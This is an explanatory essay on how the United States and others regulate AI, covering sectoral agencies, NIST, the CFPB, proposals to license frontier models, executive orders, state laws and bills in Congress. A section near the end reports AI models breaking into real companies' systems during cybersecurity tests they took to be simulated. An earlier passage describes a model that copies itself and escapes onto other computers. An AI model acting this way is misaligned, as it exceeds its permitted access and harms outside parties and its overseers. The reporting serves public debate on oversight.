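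Tenants can still sue. In Massachusetts, applicants with housing vouchers sued SafeRent, whose software scored them for landlords. They argued that the score gave too much weight to credit history and none to the voucher, and so harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside expert validated the score. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advised landlords to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects whatever HUD does.

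### NIST's voluntary framework

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had asked for in a 2020 statute. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank with a new lending model would first decide who is responsible for it (govern) and work out whom it could affect and how (map). It would then test how often the model is wrong, and for whom (measure), and use the results to fix, monitor or abandon it (manage). The framework sets no standard that a model must meet, so a bank could follow every step, find that its model wrongly refuses twice as many Black applicants as white ones, and decide to keep using it.

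Like NIST's other guidance, the framework is voluntary, but Sharma and Rozenshtein note in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (2024) that companies often adopt such guidance anyway. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives the framework some legal weight without requiring companies to use it. Under the law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's version for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

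Voluntary guidance is also open to political revision. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

### Expertise, staff and elections

The best argument for existing agencies is that they know their fields. It is easier to teach specialists in medicine or aviation how AI works than to teach AI specialists every field where people use it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. The FAA would still have to overhaul how it checks software but would not need a new law to do so. The FDA's record also supports the argument, since the agency could judge IDx-DR by the methods it uses for other diagnostic tests.

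The agencies' mixed record on speed weakens the argument that they can act faster than a new law. The CFPB explained its position on credit algorithms two years before the EU's law was in force and more than five years before the law's high-risk rules for credit scoring will apply. But the FTC acted against Rite Aid eleven years after the company started using the software and three years after it stopped. An agency that relies on enforcement usually has to wait until somebody gets hurt and then investigate.

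Agencies also need staff, and Sharma and Rozenshtein describe many of them as chronically underfunded and unable to match the salaries that AI companies pay. Europe has the same problem, and Tudorache wanted a central office partly because he doubted that 27 governments could each recruit enough experts. Political decisions made the shortage worse in the United States. In February 2025 the new administration dismissed some of the FDA's medical device reviewers, including people who worked on AI, and asked many of them back within days. In April it tried to lay off almost 1,500 of the CFPB's roughly 1,700 employees, but a court blocked the layoffs. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half.

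The CFPB then gave up one of its main tools against discrimination by algorithms. Its rules had long allowed an "effects test" in credit, much like HUD's in housing. A rule published on April 22, 2026 ended the test effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reported that the bureau had never before held that the credit law rules out such a test, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. By that spring the bureau had already told Congress that it was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

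This matters more for software than for loan officers, because a model can learn a pattern that disadvantages Black applicants without anyone at the bank intending it. Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal, because the statute requires it and the new rule did not change that. But an applicant told that her bank balance was too low would not know that the model rejects people like her more often.

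Courts may not accept the CFPB's new reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Sharma and Rozenshtein worried that this would weaken regulators, but it also makes it harder for an agency to remove a protection by reinterpreting the law. States can also fill some of the gap in federal enforcement. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and other fields, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

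The sectoral approach cannot fairly be blamed for all of this, because a new AI regulator would also have leaders appointed by the president and a budget set by Congress. The EU changed its single statute too. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 and they were in force eight months later, compared with five months for the CFPB's rule. However, the EU mostly postponed its requirements, whereas the CFPB abandoned the effects test. The American record does undermine the assumption that a law against harmful uses of AI is enough to control them, since officials must also be willing to enforce it.

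### Giving existing agencies new powers

Congress could give existing agencies more power to regulate AI. MacCarthy (2023), in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with Edelman that government should regulate uses of AI, but thought that current law was not enough. He endorsed a proposal by Alex Engler, then his colleague at the Brookings Institution, for Congress to expand what each agency can do within its own field. An agency could require companies to disclose that they use AI, let people see and correct their data, and allow them to opt out of an algorithm's decision. It could require systems to be accurate both overall and for protected groups. It could also inspect the training data and the model.

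These powers would have helped in several of the cases above. A regulator that could examine a tenant-screening model would not need to wait for rejected applicants to work out what had happened to them and sue. Congress set a small precedent with the FDA in December 2022. Makers of medical devices normally need fresh clearance for a significant change, which is awkward for a model that improves with new data. Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that a maker can update its software within agreed limits.

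New powers help less with staff shortages, and they don't help at all if an agency's leaders choose not to use them. They also apply only within each agency's field. MacCarthy recognised this limit. He thought AI could worsen invasions of privacy and political manipulation, which existing law did not adequately cover. He proposed laws against those harms, including a national privacy law, and a new regulator for digital platforms such as search engines and social media. He opposed regulating the AI models themselves.

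## Calls to license and oversee frontier models, 2023 to 2026

MacCarthy opposed regulating AI models themselves, which put him at odds with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up a new agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences where necessary. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, and audits by independent experts. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

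Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wanted a cabinet-level organisation for AI. A company would have to make a safety case, as drug makers do for the FDA, before offering a product to 100 million people, and the new organisation could recall the product afterwards. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, pointing out that nobody can build a reactor without a licence.

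Altman thought that later models approaching artificial general intelligence would need a licence, but that the models of 2023 did not. He had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

### How a licence would work

Altman gave only an outline. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) filled in much of the detail that July. Its 24 contributors included academics, think-tank researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such a law would regulate.

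They thought sectoral regulation was valuable but would probably miss some of the most severe risks. A model's dangerous abilities can go unnoticed until after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. A regulator that oversees only banks and hospitals may therefore miss dangerous uses elsewhere. Users also find ways around a developer's safeguards, and models can spread beyond the people approved to use them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted copies online.

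Put together, the two proposals would work roughly like this:

1. **Threshold.** The regulator decides which models need a licence. It has to do this before anyone knows what a model can do, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the computing power used in training. They mentioned 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any model had used by then.
2. **Permission to train.** The developer shows that it can protect the model from theft and has assessed the risks. This step is optional, but without it a company could use a dangerous model internally, or lose it to thieves, before the regulator had any say.
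3. **Tests.** The developer and outside experts check for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Altman's example was a model that can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
4. **Permission to release.** The regulator grants a licence if the developer has met the safety standards.
5. **Monitoring.** The developer reports serious accidents and repeats the risk assessment when it learns something important about the model's abilities.
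6. **Withdrawal.** The regulator revokes the licence of a company that breaks the rules.

Medicines need approval before they can be sold. Requiring permission to develop something is less common, but in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

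The threshold and the power to withdraw models are the weakest parts of the design. Better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded.

The group also said governments should license only the riskiest activities, and only if other methods look inadequate. It cautioned that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and that a regulator without enough expertise could end up serving the industry. It took no position on whether a new or an existing agency should do the work.

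### Tom Wheeler's agency without licences

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telephones, from 2013 to 2017, wanted a new agency but no licences. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, he acknowledged that existing agencies would deal with AI in their own sectors, but did not think their separate decisions would amount to a national policy. His agency would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help write a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough, and penalise companies that broke it. Like Edelman, Wheeler opposed treating all AI alike, and his agency's rules would vary with the risk.

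Wheeler objected to licences in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally had to serve the public in return for theirs, for example by offering a diversity of voices. Over the years the industry got those duties weakened or removed but kept its protection from competitors. Wheeler also expected "pirate AI", because anyone can download and modify an open-source model. He compared this to an illegal radio station his staff had once shut down, which consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

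Edelman preferred standards for the effects of all AI products, whoever makes them. The FCC regulates every device that emits a radio signal this way, including the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo.

The radio comparison is only partly convincing. The FCC has to exclude people because two stations cannot share a frequency, whereas a safety regulator could license every company that passed its tests. The tests would still cost a start-up proportionally more than they cost OpenAI. The pirates in Wheeler's example use small models, which a threshold would deliberately exempt. These pirates become a serious problem for licensing once small models can do what only frontier models could before.

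### The case for regulating uses

At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, took a position very close to Edelman's. She called AI "just a tool" and asked Congress to regulate specific uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. She didn't want a new agency, though when Graham pressed her on licences she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes." She also agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers.

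Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that rules about use would be enough, because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery's description of AI as a tool doesn't resolve this doubt, since Altman also called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and still wanted licences.

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer made a fuller case against both licences and a new agency in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, which the R Street Institute published in June 2023. They conceded that gathering technical knowledge of AI in one place might have some advantage. But they argued that deciding what to allow in policing or transport takes knowledge of those fields, which existing agencies already have. In their view, a regulator for every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator". It would also be prone to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates,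 because the leading companies would help write the first rules and could make them expensive for rivals.

The point about expertise is a good objection to Wheeler's agency, which would cover all AI, but a much weaker one to a regulator that only tests frontier models, because that job mostly requires the technical knowledge they thought might be worth gathering. Thierer separately worried that a government would need "Orwellian" surveillance to stop people from training frontier models without permission, and that China might not follow the same rules. TIME reported these concerns in a passage that the R Street Institute reposted as *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*.

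Jason Furman, the Obama economist who spoke at Edelman's 2019 congress, reached similar conclusions in *Regulating AI*, an essay for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He wrote that no "super-regulator" oversees every product that uses electricity or linear regression, so the FDA and FAA should adapt their procedures and judge AI by its results. This comparison has the same weakness as Edelman's with C++. Furman also thought a central licensing body could easily become a gatekeeper that protected big companies, and he was suspicious of technology giants that campaigned for regulation.

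Even some people who take the FDA model seriously think it fits AI badly. A drug is a well-defined product from one manufacturer, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that with a frontier model, the product is hard to define. Several companies may help build and adapt it, and nobody knows how likely the worst harms are. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing methods could solve part of the problem.

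In *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, MacCarthy (2023) proposed a regulator for digital platforms that would deal with AI only in that sector, as any sectoral regulator would, and would have no authority over general-purpose models as such. He left open whether some other body should oversee those models. He also described how an existing regulator had stopped one. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the country, then let it back in late April after OpenAI had addressed its privacy concerns. The authority could do this because privacy law there covers the whole economy, unlike American privacy law.

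Licensing and a new regulator are separate questions, and people combined the answers in several ways:

| | Licences for frontier models? | New AI regulator? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, in 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Possibly, for the highest risks | No position |
| Wheeler | No | Yes, as part of a digital agency |
| Montgomery | Potentially, for some | No |
| Chilson and Thierer | No | No |
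| Furman | Wary | No |

### Edelman's record since 2023

Edelman does not appear to have taken a public position on licensing frontier models, although AI governance is one of his research subjects. Most of his recent public work concerns international security, including his 2024 book *Rethinking Cyber Warfare*. In a contribution to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, he suggested that people's tendency "to hallucinate about AI" might prove more dangerous than the errors AI makes. In June 2026 he was a guest on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*

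Edelman has been on the programme at events run by Project Liberty, MIT Technology Review and Moody's, but the organisers' speaker pages give only his biography. He is president of the Institute for Education, a Washington group that publishes summaries of its dinners. The summaries cover what the guests discussed as a group, so they are not evidence of his own opinions.

Any comparison between Edelman and the supporters of licensing has to be inferred from his 2020 essay. A licence based on computing power applies regardless of what a model is used for, which conflicts with his view that rules should depend on the use. But his examples of diagnostic software and autopilots show that he had no general objection to requiring companies to get approval in advance. He might reject Altman's threshold and still accept that some products need approval.

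### Biden's order and the state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 combined the two approaches. He gave many agencies work in their own fields. The housing department, for example, had to explain how housing law applies to tenant-screening software, and the health department had to set up a safety programme for AI in medicine. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected a model from theft and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to release it.

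President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting requirement, because Congress had never enacted it.

States then began to regulate frontier models. In 2024 California's legislature had passed a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, an objection close to Edelman's reasoning. But in September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law that also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law that December, though neither state requires a licence.

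On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order intended to limit state regulation of AI. According to Hendrix (2025), in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, he told reporters that AI companies needed a central source of approval. He was complaining that companies had to satisfy many states, but half a year later his administration was deciding which models a company could offer.

### Export controls on two models

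In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

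That description is fair, because companies now have reason to ask before they release a model and the government has shown it can remove one. But Altman had proposed tests that a company could prepare for. In early November 2026, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without published standards, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

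In 2020 Edelman thought export controls on AI made about as much sense as export controls on C++. He was criticising blanket controls, so the Commerce Department's action against two particular models does not directly contradict him. He had recommended that existing agencies use existing law to regulate AI according to its use. Commerce was an existing agency using existing law, but it restricted the models for every customer, regardless of use.

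### Harm during testing

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

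No agency was clearly responsible for preventing this. The harm came from a developer's own testing, not from a customer using the model in a bank, a hospital or an aircraft. The Justice Department can prosecute hacking, but the main federal statute covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and the developers had not meant to. The owners of the systems can sue for damages. NIST can only publish advice on how to isolate a test. None of them inspects a company's test environment in advance.

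Even finding out about such incidents can depend on the developer. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* casts doubt on whether state laws are well equipped for such events, and also identifies important limits in the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models.

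The FTC comes closest to having authority, because its ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers most industries. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company warned that the investigation could be costly and might change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

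The FTC, founded in 1914, may influence the design of frontier models without any new law. But it began investigating that summer, when the companies already had models on the market. It can punish a company that misled customers about its safeguards, but it has no general power to approve a model or the way a company tests it.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to fill this gap. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them:

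| Proposal | Main sponsor | How it differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

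The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the test incidents, because it would have evaluators present before release and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

All three proposals compromise on whether to create a new agency. Each would set up a new, specialised AI regulator but place it inside the Commerce Department, which already runs export controls and contains NIST. This need not make it weak, since the FAA and FDA also sit inside larger departments. But the regulator would not have much independence from the president, because the commerce secretary would oversee it.

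Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argues that this has made strong AI legislation much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.
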